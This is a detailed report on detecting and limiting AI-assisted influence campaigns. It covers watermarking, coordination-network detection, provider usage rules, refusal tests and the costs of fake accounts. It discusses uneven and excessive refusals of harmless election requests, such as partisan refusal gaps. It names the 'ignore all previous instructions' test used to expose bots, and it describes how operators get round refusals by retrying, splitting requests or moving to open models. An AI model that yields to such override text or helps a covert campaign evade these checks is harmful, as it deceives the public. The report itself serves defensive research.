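Honest use of AI is the main reason that flagging machine-written posts is an imprecise way to find campaigns, and better detectors can't fix this. A perfect detector would still flag a neighbour's planning objection drafted by a model and a shopkeeper's post that a model had corrected for English. Suppose 1% of all posts came from campaigns, and a fifth of campaign posts and a tenth of honest posts were machine-written. A machine-written post would then have only about a 2% chance of coming from a campaign.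 The real difference between campaign and honest posts may be even smaller. *Beyond speculation* (2025) ran detectors on real and fake news and found only a slightly higher share of machine-written text among the fakes.

An operation can also do without machine-written text, as the lead generators in the net neutrality case did. Text from open-weight models may carry no watermark. A developer can build one into a model's parameters, as Dao and colleagues note, and users can't easily disable it. But developers don't have to do this, and adding a watermark later won't change copies that people have already downloaded. Machine authorship is therefore neither necessary nor sufficient to establish that an influence operation took place, and investigators still have to show that somebody directed the posts and hid their role.

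### Why watermarks are still useful

Anthropic's *How Claude's text watermark works* (2026) says that watermarks need no extra tokens and have a negligible effect on speed. Operators can evade watermarks if they take care, but many don't, as the garbled article on the Ghanaian news site illustrates.

Campaigns also produce a lot of long text, where watermarks work best. The French agency's network published thousands of articles, and letters to regulators or legislators are often several hundred words long. A newspaper that receives an article from an unknown journalist could test it for a watermark before publication, as one check among several.

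Short posts become useful evidence when investigators combine them. Fifty posts of 25 tokens contain 1,250 tokens, and at γ = 0.5 they need only 696 green ones, or 56%, to reach z = 4. Even a weak watermark with a 60% green share would give a z of about 7. The investigators must choose the group for some other reason, such as accounts that post at the same moments, because selecting the posts with the most green tokens would raise z even without a watermark. They should also count a repeated phrase only once. A positive result would show that one company's model probably helped to write the group's posts, though the accounts could still belong to real people.

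Watermarking most directly benefits the model's provider. If a platform sends the provider a batch of suspicious text, the provider can check whether its own model was involved before searching its records for the user. Anthropic says the watermark does not identify the user. Nemecek and colleagues point out that outsiders can't verify this, because a company could give each customer a different key and check which one matches the text.

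Few people can run these checks. Anthropic offers its detector to groups such as regulators, journalists, fact-checkers and researchers. OpenAI's *Content provenance* limits text checks to approved organisations, including academic institutions, citing the risk of missed watermarks and false positives. In *Despite the EU AI Act’s watermarking rule, AI firms struggle to recognise* (Byrne, 2026), Scott Aaronson, who used to work at OpenAI and proposed an early watermark in 2022, said he was "disappointed" by the lack of effective tools for the public. Neither company lists social media platforms among the groups it names, although platforms see the suspicious posts first. Giving platforms' investigators access would carry less risk than opening the detectors to everyone, and would let them test groups of accounts they already suspect.

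## Finding accounts that act together

Investigators have to find a group of accounts before they can test it for a watermark. Most methods for finding one look for accounts that behave more alike than independent people would, rather than trying to decide whether any one account is a bot. They can therefore find a team of paid writers as well as a team of agents, and they don't need labelled examples of earlier campaigns.

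### How a coordination network is built

Pacheco, Hui and colleagues (2020), in *Uncovering Coordinated Networks on Social Media*, set out the standard method in four steps:

1. Choose a trace, meaning some recorded behaviour that independent people would rarely have in common, and collect it for every account. Links, images, hashtags, posting times and changes of username can all serve. Drop accounts that have done too little to compare.
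2. Connect each account to its traces, and give rare traces more weight. Two people who share the same front-page story have little in common, because thousands of others share it too.
3. Calculate how similar each pair of accounts is, and keep only the strongest links.
4. Find the clusters that these links form, and have a person examine them.

A common weight for a trace is ln(N/n), where N is the number of accounts in the data and n is the number that share the trace. Suppose 500 of 1,000 accounts link to news story P, 500 link to news story Q, and five link to article X. Each news story has a weight of ln 2, or about 0.69, and the article has a weight of ln 200, or about 5.30.

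| Account | Story P (0.69) | Story Q (0.69) | Article X (5.30) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ana | Yes | No | Yes |
| Ben | No | Yes | Yes |
| Cleo | Yes | Yes | No |

Each pair has exactly one link in common, so a simple count can't tell the pairs apart. Cosine similarity, which runs from 0 to 1 here, takes the weights into account:

similarity = Σ aᵢbᵢ / (√Σaᵢ² × √Σbᵢ²).

Here aᵢ and bᵢ are the two accounts' weights for item i, or zero if the account did not share it. Ana and Ben score 5.30² / (0.69² + 5.30²), or 0.98. Cleo scores 0.09 with either of them. A cutoff of 0.9 would link Ana and Ben and leave Cleo out.

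Sharing one obscure article would be weak evidence that a real Ana and Ben were coordinating, since they might be neighbours who read the same local blog. In a study of tweets about the White Helmets, a volunteer organisation in Syria, Pacheco and colleagues applied this calculation to retweets, including only accounts with at least ten. They kept the top 0.5% of links between accounts and found separate clusters amplifying messages for and against the organisation.

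Their case studies also suggest why looking for bots is not enough. In two of the three studies where they could check, a bot detector gave most of the coordinated accounts human-like scores.

### Fifty million pairs

Ten thousand accounts make 10,000 × 9,999 / 2 pairs, or about 50 million. If a method links one innocent pair in a million, it would produce about 50 false links. A million accounts make about 500 billion pairs, and the same error rate would produce about half a million false links.

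Looking for clusters removes many of these errors. If 50 false links fell at random among 10,000 accounts, nearly all would be isolated pairs, and only about four in ten such data sets would contain even a chain of three accounts. A campaign of 20 accounts could produce up to 190 links among its members. But false links don't fall at random. Supporters of the same football club read and share the same articles, so they can form a cluster without anybody directing them.

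Another weakness of keeping a fixed percentage of links is that some always remain, even in data with no campaign. Pacheco and colleagues proposed fixing this with a null model, a simulation of what the data would look like without coordination. A researcher shuffles which accounts shared which items, recalculates the similarities, and repeats this many times to see how often chance produces a match as close as the real one. To expect fewer than one false link among 50 million pairs, she would have to reject any match that chance produces more than once in 50 million tries.

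A single trace rarely provides evidence that strong, so it makes sense to combine several, as *A null model to detect coordinated online behavior* (2026) does. If two independent tests each err once in 1,000 times, both would err on the same pair once in a million. But links and hashtags are not independent, because people who care about a subject tend to share both. A shuffle that ignores people's interests will make the football supporters look coordinated, however many traces it uses.

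### The fox8 botnet

The machine-written posts in the Fox8-23 test set came from 1,140 Twitter accounts that mostly promoted cryptocurrency. Yang and Menczer (2023), in *Anatomy of an AI-powered malicious social botnet*, found the accounts because their operator had carelessly let them post ChatGPT's refusals. A search for "as an ai language model" led to 9,112 accounts, but in a sample of 100, about three-quarters probably belonged to people quoting ChatGPT. Some of the others repeatedly linked to the same three websites, so the researchers collected every account that linked to any of them.

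Botometer, a tool that scores accounts one at a time on more than 1,000 features, missed nearly all of the accounts in the network. They were much easier to spot as a group. They had about 14 followers inside the network on average, with far less variation than among ordinary users. Any two members were about 12 times as likely to have exchanged a reply as two accounts in a comparison group that had posted about AI. The three websites shared an IP address, and all were registered on 8 or 9 February 2023.

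Yang and Menczer used the common websites to select the accounts, so those websites are not evidence that a detector would have found the network. The pattern of followers and replies is better evidence. The researchers write in their abstract that coordination patterns can expose the botnet, but they did not run a coordination detector on it and count the detector's mistakes.

They expected later operators to filter out refusals or move to open models. At least the move to open models has happened. The Jerusalem Post's *NYT* summarises a New York Times investigation into groups in China, Iran and Israel that used open-source AI to run thousands of autonomous accounts.

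Yang and Menczer credit two Twitter users with the idea of searching for refusals. Other users test a suspected bot by telling it to ignore its previous instructions and, for example, provide a cupcake recipe. Day, Jezierska and Woodgate (2026), in *IGNORE ALL PREVIOUS INSTRUCTIONS*, defend this as a non-violent way to expose manipulation, and one that does no harm if the account turns out to be human. But their main example is an unverified screenshot, and a person could post a recipe as a joke. They also concede that people may mistake a bot for a human if it resists the test. The test may occasionally catch a badly built bot, but it can't rule out that an account is a bot or identify other accounts in the network.

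### Detectors against simulated campaigns

Researchers rarely have a complete list of a real botnet's members, so they have built artificial botnets. Qiao, Li and colleagues (2024), in *BotSim*, added 1,000 accounts run by OpenAI's GPT-4o-mini to data from 1,907 real Reddit users and tested 11 existing detection methods. One method that relied on text classified 51% of accounts correctly, less than the 66% it would have got by labelling every account human. The best method, which also used records of who replied to whom, reached 90%, compared with 87% on TwiBot-20, an older set of Twitter accounts.

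That 90% is probably too high for real platforms. The researchers had collected the human posts beforehand, so no human in the data replied to a bot, and a detector could learn to look for accounts that nobody answers. When they reversed some of the links to imitate replies from humans, accuracy at first fell. They also retrained every method on the new data, so the results show which kinds of evidence still work against language-model bots, but not how a detector trained only on older bots would perform.

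In *TeleTwin*, Antonakaki and Ioannidis (2026) tested coordination more directly. They collected 1.07 million messages from 195 public Telegram channels that covered the wars in Gaza and between Israel and Iran in 2025. They then added fictional campaigns of 5, 10 or 20 channels to the real data. Each campaign channel published ten ordinary posts a day in a borrowed style, plus one or four posts pushing an invented claim.

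| What the detector looks for | AUC when the campaign shows this signal | AUC when it doesn't |
|---|---|---|
| Identical text | 1.00 | 0.36–0.53 |
| The same links | 1.00 | About chance |
| Posts at the same moments | 0.95–0.97 | 0.42–0.54 |

An operator who knows which signal a detector uses can often avoid producing it, and language models make it especially easy to avoid repeating text. Similar wording was a more durable signal, with an AUC of 0.86 to 0.93 for most reworded campaigns that used distinctive names, but the AUC was 0.63 for a campaign with only five channels.

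The best detector compared the meanings of posts. It used a model that converts each post into a list of numbers. Posts with similar meanings get similar numbers, even if one is in English and the other in Russian. The detector's AUC was 1.00 for every campaign with four campaign posts per channel per day.

Quiet campaigns were much harder to find. When each channel posted one vague claim a day in its own voice, the AUC was still 0.87, but the ten channels ranked most suspicious usually included none from the campaign. To catch 80% of the campaign's channels, the detector also had to flag about 17% of ordinary channels. With ten campaign channels among up to 195 ordinary ones, that means about 32 false alarms for eight campaign channels caught.

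The false alarms were also uneven across groups. In that test, the detector flagged 30% of channels offering "alternative" views of geopolitics, 2% of Palestinian and Arab channels, and no Israeli ones. But the detector based on similar wording flagged 62.5% of Israeli channels in a test set during the June 2025 war. There were only eight Israeli channels, so these rates are rough. A platform would need to check each detector separately, because it can't assume that errors will always affect the same side.

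TeleTwin also includes a simulation of the Telegram network. A single open-weight model wrote the posts for 100 agents, each based on a real channel, while 20 state-affiliated channels kept their real posts. The simulation followed the daily rise and fall of interest in the conflict fairly well, with a correlation of 0.86. However, every detector failed in the simulation. Even the detector that compared meanings had an AUC of only 0.57 to 0.61, mainly because the ordinary simulated channels were so alike. Their median coordination score was about 40 times that of the real channels.

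Antonakaki and Ioannidis warn that real platforms could move in this direction as more people write with AI. The effect would probably be weaker there, because people use different models and write about different things. The simulation also suggests that, even without AI-written posts, a detector that relies on meaning has trouble distinguishing a campaign from the people it has convinced. In one set-up, 11 of the roughly 65 ordinary channels that the detector flagged had repeated the campaign's claims after seeing them.

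### Signals that may remain

Agents promoting the same claim may write posts that stay close in meaning even when the wording varies, as in the experiment by Orlando and colleagues. Smith, Ehrett and Warren (2024), in *Unsupervised detection of coordinated information operations in the wild*, look for groups of accounts that have similar characteristics and also promote similar narratives. On five real Twitter operations, using both signals improved a combined measure of precision and recall by a factor of 1.3 to 4.8 over either one alone. The method still worked when the campaign was a tiny share of the discussion, as is usual on a large platform.

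Infrastructure is harder to vary than text because each additional server, phone or payment method costs money. Outsiders can sometimes see part of it, as with the fox8 websites, but normally only the platform has records of logins and devices.

Username histories can also reveal accounts that act together. Pacheco and colleagues looked for Twitter accounts that had used the same username at different times, a pattern that rewriting posts would not hide. They found 23 accounts that took over one abusive user's name within five days in March 2017. Another group of six accounts passed seven names among themselves, including @ProTrumpMvmt and @AntiTrumpMvmt, and appeared to be trying to raise money from both sides.

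Finally, a campaign needs some accounts to amplify others. X found about 200,000 Chinese bot accounts in 2026, 200 of which posted content against AI, according to TechRadar's *X says it found and took down a Chinese bot farm*. These accounts also amplified posts by real Americans. Those Americans could easily end up in the same cluster as the bots, so investigators need to know who amplified whom as well as which accounts are linked.

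No study as controlled as TeleTwin has tested any of these four signals on agents that keep the same personas for months. TeleTwin's campaign channels had only two weeks of history, and its detectors did not examine logins or account age.

### Movements that look like campaigns

The main objection to coordination detection is that genuine movements also coordinate. Unions ask members to post at noon, and protesters agree on a hashtag. *Coordinated Inauthentic Behavior and Information Spreading on Twitter* (2025) treats coordination, inauthenticity and harm as separate properties, any of which can occur without the others. It notes that researchers have detected coordination well but have had only limited success in telling authentic from inauthentic coordination.

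The largest cluster that Pacheco and colleagues found in tweets from 22 October 2018 shows how difficult it can be to tell astroturfing from genuine opinion. Its 404 accounts had posted through an app called "Backfire Trump", which tweeted at President Trump whenever somebody died from gun violence. The posts were automated, coordinated and political, but if the account holders had chosen to install the app and agreed with its message, they were real citizens expressing their own opinion.

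Bursts of activity are also an unreliable sign of deception. Vargas, Emami and Traynor (2020), in *On the Detection of Disinformation Campaign Activity with Network Analysis*, trained a classifier on ten state-backed Twitter campaigns and four legitimate communities: members of the US Congress, British MPs, academics and random users. When it was trained on earlier activity from the same campaigns, up to 98.5% of its alarms were correct. For new campaigns, the figure fell to about 60%, and to 28% in a version with fewer training campaigns and a larger share of legitimate communities. The classifier often misclassified Congress as a campaign around the 2019 State of the Union address, and the British Parliament on Remembrance Sunday, because many politicians were reacting to the same event at once.

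The usual reply is that a detector should be used to start an investigation, not to decide its result. Vargas and colleagues intended their classifier to supply evidence to human analysts, and Pacheco and colleagues recommend inspecting every suspicious cluster by hand. An investigator can then look into whether the account holders are who they say they are and whether somebody is secretly directing them, which the detector can't determine. Posts by a union's members might match one another in text and timing as closely as posts by the accounts that shared near-identical graphics about Sudan on 4 June 2026. But the union's members would log in from their own phones, and the union could show that it had asked them to post.

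This reply is convincing only if the platform investigates before it acts. If it automatically suspended every cluster flagged by a detector with TeleTwin's error rate for quiet campaigns, it would silence four ordinary channels for each campaign channel it caught. If a movement's accounts were wrongly suspended in the week before an election, restoring them afterwards wouldn't make up for the lost time. A government could also use the software to find real opponents who organise online. Antonakaki and Ioannidis therefore advise against using any of their detectors without human review.

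### Deciding which clusters matter

A platform may find more clusters than its staff can investigate, and some will have reached almost nobody. Di Marco, Cinelli and colleagues (2026), in *Optimal and heuristic strategies for evaluating the influence of coordinated behavior*, measure how much a coordinated group contributed to a cascade, the branching chain of reposts that follows a post. They count the accounts outside the group that reposted directly from a member, then compare this with the highest count that the same number of members could have achieved anywhere in the cascade:

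ρ = observed influence / best possible influence.

If six outsiders reposted directly from a group's members, and 60 would have done so if the members had held the best positions, ρ is 0.1. An algorithm finds the best positions by working from the ends of the branches back to the original post, keeping the best result for each possible number of members at each step.

In larger cascades from Twitter during the 2019 British election, ρ was often about 0.1, which is low, but the standard is very demanding. The best position in a cascade is often the original author's. That author may be a party leader, whose position a group of ordinary supporters could never occupy. The researchers also had to reconstruct the cascades from records of who followed whom, because Twitter's data link every repost to the original author. A similarity method had selected the accounts treated as coordinated, so they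 may well have included genuine activists.

Verified state-backed operations appeared better placed to spread messages. Di Marco and colleagues simulated how a message would spread through these operations' retweet networks, giving it a 30% chance of passing along each link. They compared each operation's accounts with an equal number at the core of its network. The operation's accounts reached more people than the core accounts in most of the Iranian networks and in those from Ecuador and Cuba, but did less well in those from Russia, China and Thailand.

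These results measure the accounts' position in the network. They don't show whether an operation persuaded anyone or what share of Twitter's users it reached. The researchers built each network from an operation's accounts and a control group interested in the same topics, and the operation's accounts made up 37% of the Emirati network. For a platform deciding what to investigate first, the number of outside reposts may be more useful than either comparison. A cluster whose members only repost one another can usually wait, but one that many real people have begun to repost needs attention quickly. This count is available only once a message has started to spread, so it can't help a platform stop a campaign before it reaches anyone.

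## Limiting who can use the models and for what

The provider of a hosted model can act before any post reaches a platform, because operators need an account and have to send requests to the model. Providers check people when they sign up, restrict what they may ask for, and limit or ban accounts that misuse the service. Almost all of these controls also hinder people who have nothing to do with propaganda.

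### Getting an account

Regional blocks rely mainly on a user's internet address, which shows roughly where a connection comes from, so they mostly stop people who don't use a VPN. OpenAI judged that one group of VPN users was probably in mainland China, partly because they wrote in simplified Chinese characters and mostly worked during mainland office hours. Such clues take time to collect, so they can't keep anyone out at the start. A block on Russia also shuts out Russian journalists and opposition activists, who have legitimate reasons to want help writing in English.

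Account and payment checks make new accounts harder to open by requiring an email address, a phone number or a bank card. They burden people who have no card or need to stay anonymous. They also don't reliably limit each person to one account, as the Bangladeshi operator's 29 Claude accounts show.

According to Musser (2023), in *A Cost Analysis of Generative Language Models and Influence Operations*, early users of GPT-3 had to describe their plans before they got access, and OpenAI dropped the waiting list after about 18 months. According to the changelog in OpenAI's *Usage policies* (2026), the company clarified in February 2021 that developers could not build any generators of tweets or Instagram posts. In November 2022 it stopped requiring developers to register their applications and said it would monitor for violations instead. Registration gave a reviewer a stated purpose to check,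 but an operator could lie about it, and honest developers had to wait.

OpenAI now verifies organisations mainly for sensitive uses. Its *Election information and safeguards in 2026* (2026) describes special access to cyber-defence models for makers of voting systems registered with the US Election Assistance Commission. For other exceptions to its rules, OpenAI considers the partner, the proposed use and the safeguards. A provider could require similar proof of registration from anyone who wants political text in bulk, but a new residents' group may have none. The check would also miss some operators, because the French advertising agency and the Istanbul technology company in Anthropic's cases were apparently real businesses.

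### The rules on political persuasion

OpenAI's current policy took effect on 20 November 2026. It bans use for "political campaigning, lobbying, foreign or domestic election interference, or demobilization activities", and separately for "deceit, fraud, scams, spam, or impersonation". OpenAI's *Political Campaigning Restrictions* defines "campaigning" as producing or distributing messages at scale for or against a candidate, party or ballot measure. It prohibits "fake voter letters, fake comments" and "other astroturfed activity", as well as campaign messages tailored to individuals, "even if a human reviews them before they are sent". Campaign staff may still use ChatGPT for research, internal memos and speeches that a person will deliver.

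Anthropic once had a similar rule, stated in *U.S. elections readiness* (2024): "We prohibit the use of our products for political campaigning and lobbying." The company revised its policy in September 2025. According to *Anthropic tightens Claude usage policy, bans CBRN and high‑yield explosive assistance* (2025), a summary of press coverage, the political rules now cover only uses that are "deceptive, disruptive to democratic processes, or involve voter/campaign targeting". In *An update on our election safeguards* (April 2026), Anthropic treats creating campaign content as a legitimate request and defines influence operations by their use of "fake personas, fabricated content, or deceptive amplification".

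Google's rule also depends on deception. Google's *Generative AI Prohibited Use Policy* bans using generated content for "frauds, scams or other deceptive actions".

A ban on generating messages at scale is easier to apply than a rule against deception, since a provider can count the messages in a chat record but usually can't see who will post them. But the ban also stops honest people, such as a candidate for town council, from having ChatGPT write emails for different groups of voters. A rule against deception is fairer to them, but the provider often has to guess whether a request is deceptive.

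A usage policy has little effect if the model still produces prohibited content. In an early test, the Mozilla Foundation took about five minutes to produce personalised campaign ads for the US election with an ordinary ChatGPT subscription, although OpenAI already had a policy against building campaign applications.

### Tests of refusal

Williams, Burke-Moore and colleagues (2025), in *Large language models can consistently generate high-quality content for election disinformation operations*, tested 13 models released between 2019 and April 2024. They wrote 2,200 requests for news articles, account biographies, posts and replies to use in British disinformation campaigns. Half the requests concerned voting, with claims such as a changed polling date, and half concerned members of parliament. The researchers did not use tricks to get round refusals. Only three models, Llama 2, Gemma and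 Gemini 1.0 Pro, explicitly refused more than 10% of requests in any part of the test.

All three models were also much more likely to refuse to write as a right-wing person than as a left-wing one, and they refused more often when the claim was about a woman or a Labour MP. A provider that wants people of all parties to trust its model can't accept these differences.

Williams and colleagues slightly overstate their findings in their abstract, which says that the models that refused malicious requests also refused harmless questions about elections. According to their results section, Gemini 1.0 Pro answered the harmless questions, and the refusals they examined came from a lack of up-to-date information, not from caution.

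Newer models do much better on tests of this kind. Anthropic gave two models 300 harmful and 300 legitimate requests about elections. Claude Opus 4.7 responded appropriately every time and Sonnet 4.6 did so 99.8% of the time. In longer simulated conversations that imitated an influence operation step by step, the figures fell to 94% for Opus 4.7 and 90% for Sonnet 4.6. Anthropic says it adds monitoring and a system prompt (a set of standing instructions) when it deploys the models. The company wrote both the policy and the test, so the results can't be compared directly with those of Williams and colleagues.

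Even when the failure rate is only 6%, an operator can start another conversation and try again. If each attempt independently had a 6% chance of success, 20 attempts would give a 71% chance of at least one success. Real failures probably cluster in certain scenarios, so some operators would succeed on the first attempt and others never would.

### When each request is harmless

A Kenyan who is glad about her electricity bill might ask a model for a short comment welcoming the government's decision to stop a price rise. The operator who wanted posts praising the energy minister might ask for the same thing. If their wording is the same, no amount of training will let the model tell them apart. If one such request in 1,000 comes from an operator, a model that refused them all would turn down 999 legitimate requests for each one it rightly blocked.

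Many of the requests that Williams and colleagues used could also have legitimate purposes. Two hundred of them are only for the Twitter biography of a left-wing or right-wing resident of a British town, which a novelist might also want. One of the claims about MPs is that the MP approved a new nuclear power station. The researchers suggest looking for patterns of misuse across many requests, and do not argue that models should refuse everything in their set.

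Refusals are a bigger obstacle to delegating a campaign to an agent than to producing the campaign's text. A request for 50 comments in 50 different voices is more suspicious than a request for one, and so is an instruction file that states a covert aim, like the one behind the campaign against the Muslim Brotherhood. An operator can avoid both signs by asking for comments one at a time and leaving out the purpose. But an agent that doesn't know the goal can't plan the campaign or decide which posts to answer, so the operator has to do that work.

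### The campaign against Sanae Takaichi

In October 2025, a user openly asked ChatGPT for help discrediting Takaichi, who had criticised the state of human rights in Inner Mongolia, a region of northern China. The user's plan included hostile comments, complaints to politicians from invented foreign residents, posts stirring up anger about living costs and American tariffs, and positive comments about conditions in Inner Mongolia.

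After ChatGPT refused, the campaign apparently went ahead without it. The user later returned with a status report, one of several on what the user called "cyber special operations". It broadly matched the plan but left out Inner Mongolia. It also included a hashtag meaning "right-wing symbiont", which OpenAI's investigators then found on X, Blogspot and the Japanese art site Pixiv. The posts did not appear to come from OpenAI's models.

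The campaign reached almost nobody. In late November its YouTube videos had single-digit views, and its most-viewed meme on Pixiv had 108. The ChatGPT user reported that platforms removed almost 200 of the operation's accounts within days. The public evidence suggests that the platforms hindered the campaign more than ChatGPT's refusal did.

It is less clear that another model replaced ChatGPT. According to one of the user's monthly reports, teams in the user's province had experimented with DeepSeek-R1 and Qwen2.5 on their own machines. OpenAI could not confirm this and does not tie either model to the posts about Takaichi in its report. The province also had 300 human operators, according to the user, and they could have written the comments themselves.

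The refusal may have somewhat lowered the quality of the operators' work. Their first hashtag was in awkward Japanese, and a more natural version appeared in November. A good model could have supplied the natural version at the start, though this is only a guess.

### Limits, bans and resold access

Rate limits cap how much an account can generate in a given time, and providers can enforce them just by counting output. They can slow someone who wants thousands of articles, but they are a poor defence against short comments. A thousand comments of 40 tokens each come to 40,000 tokens, about the length of a novella. A limit low enough to prevent that would also stop a translator working on a book.

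Companies ban accounts based on records of what those accounts have done, which investigators examine after users have gained access (see the later section on auditing). A mistakenly banned customer may lose work that depends on the account, so OpenAI lets users appeal. Google notifies users of confirmed violations and may restrict those who repeat them. The notice gives an honest user a chance to stop, but a propaganda operator also learns from it that Google has noticed.

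Resold and stolen accounts undermine the checks at sign-up because the location, bank card and company on file belong to somebody else. OpenAI now requires prior approval for services that give other people direct access to its models, but not for apps that only use a model to power a feature. Musser notes that a provider can cut off an app's developer if the app's users abuse the model. The threat of being cut off gives the developer a reason to watch for abuse, but a cutoff can also take the service away from the app's other users.

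### What a comment costs

Musser's model compares the cost of hired writers with that of people who check machine-written posts. If a writer earns w dollars an hour and writes L posts an hour, each post costs w/L. With a language model, each usable post costs

(w/(αL) + c)/p.

Here α is how many times faster a person can prompt the model and check a post than write one, c is the cost of running the model for one post, and p is the share of posts that are usable. Because c is tiny, using the model is cheaper than writing posts by hand roughly whenever α is greater than 1/p. If prompting and checking is four times as fast as writing, just over one post in four has to be usable.

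Musser took estimates of wages ($1.41 to $9.53 an hour) and output (5 to 25 posts an hour) mostly from reporting on Russian "troll farms". On average across these ranges, a model broke even when 25% of its posts were usable. If 75% were usable, an operator would save about $3 million on 10 million posts, with a 95% interval of $430,000 to $9.4 million.

Monitoring adds λP to the cost of each generated post, where λ is the chance that the post leads to detection and P is the operator's cost per detection. Musser assumes that a detected operator loses half an hour to two hours of a worker's time opening a new account. If hired writers were the only alternative, monitoring would have to catch about 4% of posts to make the operator give up the model.

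An unmonitored model changes this result. If an open model is 90% as reliable as the monitored one, a detection rate of about 0.2% is enough to make the operator switch. Monitoring then can't add more than $250,000 to the cost of 10 million posts, or 2.5 cents a post. (Musser's sensitivity analysis gives $740,000 for a pair of models that are even closer in reliability, but his formula gives only about $96,000 on average, so the larger figure seems to be a mistake.)

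The following illustration updates the price of running a model but keeps Musser's midpoint values for labour: $5.47 an hour, 15 comments an hour, and checking six times as fast as writing. Brain Drip, a website about AI, listed the open-weight model MiniMax M2.5 at $0.30 per million tokens read and $1.10 per million written in early 2026. At those prices, a 40-token comment written from 500 tokens of instructions costs about $0.0002. The illustration assumes that the monitored model costs 20 times as much, the top of the range Brain Drip gives for Claude Opus. The usable shares are also assumptions.

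| Method (illustration only) | Cost of a million usable comments |
|---|---|
| Hired writers | $365,000 |
| Monitored model, 95% usable, one detection per 1,000 outputs | $75,000 |
| Monitored model, 95% usable, no detections | $68,000 |
| Open-weight model, 90% usable | $68,000 |
| Open-weight model, nobody checks the comments | about $200 |

In this example, monitoring adds about 10% to the operator's costs, which the operator can avoid by switching to the open model. Not checking the comments at all would save more, and an operator might accept that if quality hardly matters. The open model's price is what a hosting company charges, and the host could in principle also monitor for abuse. An operator who wants nobody else to see the requests has to provide the hardware.

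### Moving to open-weight models

The displacement argument is that strict controls mainly push operators towards models that nobody monitors. The strength of this argument depends partly on how good those models are. Raschka (2026), in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, measured the gap by finding when a publicly available closed model first matched the best open model's score on a general index. On 3 December 2026 the best open-weight model was Kimi K3.1 Pro, whose score Claude Fable 5.1 had reached 93 days earlier. The research group Epoch AI estimates that the gap has averaged four months since January 2026. *How far behind are open models?* estimates four to six months on public tests but eight to ten on private ones, which suggests that public scores make open models look better than they are.

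Even ten months would make little difference to short comments. Williams and colleagues asked 2,340 people to judge whether texts came from a human or a machine, and nine of the 13 models passed as human at least half the time on average. Phi-2, a 2023 open model small enough to run on a personal computer, did about as well as GPT-4, released the same year.

The gap between closed and open models matters more for agents that run a whole campaign, but even there it may not last long. A version of Claude Fable 5.1 with less refusal training was among those that scored near Anthropic's higher threshold for harmful manipulation. Kimi K3.1 Pro now matches Fable 5.1 on Raschka's index, and anyone can download Kimi and retrain it to refuse less. Equal scores on a general index don't show that the two models are equally good at running fake accounts. To find out, somebody would need to run Anthropic's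 campaign test on Kimi.

Defenders of access controls reply that the controls still slow operators down and expose some of them. Convenience seems to keep many operators on monitored services. Musser suggests that propagandists may choose the option that is easiest to adopt, even if another is cheaper. He also estimates that adapting an open model for $600 pays off only above roughly 130,000 posts, if the monitored model is equally reliable and its provider detects one post in 1,000. The Bangladeshi operation's known output of about 1,800 headlines and stories was far below that. The user in the Takaichi case returned to ChatGPT even though colleagues reportedly had models of their own. But providers see only the operators who stay or come back, so these cases can't show how many have left.

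Detection could also cost an operator much more than Musser assumes. If a provider told the platforms about an operation and they removed fake accounts that would cost $1,000 to replace, even one detection per 10,000 outputs would add an average of 10 cents to the cost of each output. That is more than it costs to check a comment in the illustration. If the provider bans the user and tells nobody, the operator loses only the time it takes to open another account.

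## Checking that an account belongs to a person

Losing an account hurts an operator only if a new one is hard to get. A comment from an open-weight model costs about 0.02 cents if nobody checks it, but every invented citizen also needs an account that a platform will open and then leave alone for a while. An account that costs a dollar adds 10 cents to the cost of each comment if the platform removes it after ten comments, and a tenth of a cent if it survives for a thousand.

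### The market in phone verifications

Most platforms text a code to a new user's phone and ask the user to enter it. Sellers with thousands of SIM cards will receive the code for a customer, typically for less than 30 US cents, according to The Jerusalem Post. *Mapping the online manipulation economy* (*Science*, 2025) introduced a daily index of these prices for 197 countries and more than 500 platforms.

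The Cambridge researchers found 17 sellers, ranked them by web traffic and used four of the top ten at any one time. According to beSpacific's *The Cambridge Online Trust & Safety Index*, they wanted sellers with public prices and stock. The index may therefore miss sellers who deal privately. The University of Cambridge's *Price of a bot army revealed across hundreds of online platforms* gives average prices for the year to July 2025.

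| One phone verification | Average price |
|---|---|
| With a Japanese number, any platform | $4.93 |
| With an Australian number, any platform | $3.24 |
| With a US number, any platform | $0.26 |
| With a British number, any platform | $0.10 |
| With a Russian number, any platform | $0.08 |
| For WhatsApp, any country | $1.02 |
| For Telegram, any country | $0.89 |
| For TikTok or LinkedIn, any country | $0.11 |
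| For X or Instagram, any country | $0.10 |

The researchers attribute the high Japanese and Australian prices to the cost of SIM cards and to photo-ID rules. These prices protect Japanese users less than they seem to, because an operator can register a Facebook account with a Russian number and still post about Japan. But on WhatsApp and Telegram, other users can see the number, so an operator who wants to pass as a local needs a local number.

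The same difference appeared before elections. In the 30 days before 61 national elections, prices rose by an average of 12% for Telegram and 15% for WhatsApp, but the researchers found no link for Facebook or Instagram. They think influence operations probably increased demand. This fits with prices rising where a local number matters, but the index doesn't show who the buyers were. The increase may be useful as a warning sign, but it is too small to stop an operator, since 15% adds only 15 cents to a price of one dollar.

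A cheap verification may not produce a working account. The researchers' attempts to verify US Facebook accounts succeeded 21% of the time with one large seller and over 90% of the time with another. Much of the difference came from the first seller's use of virtual numbers, which many platforms now block. Without refunds, a 26-cent verification that worked 21% of the time would cost about $1.24 per verified account.

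Operators can also rent accounts that already exist. For its report *Social Media Manipulation for Sale* (2026), NATO StratCom COE, a research centre in Riga, bought fake engagement on seven platforms in late 2025. According to PPC Land, a marketing news site, more than 30,000 accounts delivered over 100,000 units of engagement for about €252, or less than one cent per account. Four weeks later, most platforms hadn't removed the majority of the accounts, though the Russian network VKontakte had removed 96%.

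Phone checks therefore do little to keep fake accounts out. The operators of the campaign against Takaichi lost almost 200 accounts within days. At the index's average prices, verifying 200 new accounts on X would cost about $20, or nearly $1,000 with Japanese numbers. But a new account has no followers, history or place in a community. These take time to rebuild, which is the main reason accounts are scarcer than text.

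### What each check shows

| Check | What passing it shows | What it costs to pass | What it reveals |
|---|---|---|---|
| Phone code | Somebody can receive texts at that number | From about 8 cents | A number that can link a person's accounts on different sites |
| Bank card or subscription | Somebody has a working card | Any fee, plus the card itself, which some people can't get | Payment details |
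| Photo of an identity document, with a selfie | Somebody has matching images, which may be fake | Little for an operator with good image software | Legal name, date of birth and face |
| Face or fingerprint unlock on a phone | A person is holding the phone | A few seconds | Almost nothing, because the phone does the matching |
| Iris scan at a dedicated device | A person with these irises has not enrolled before | A trip to the device | No identity, if the system works as promised |
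| Displayed country | The platform thinks the account is based there | The price of disguising a connection | The user's country, to every reader |

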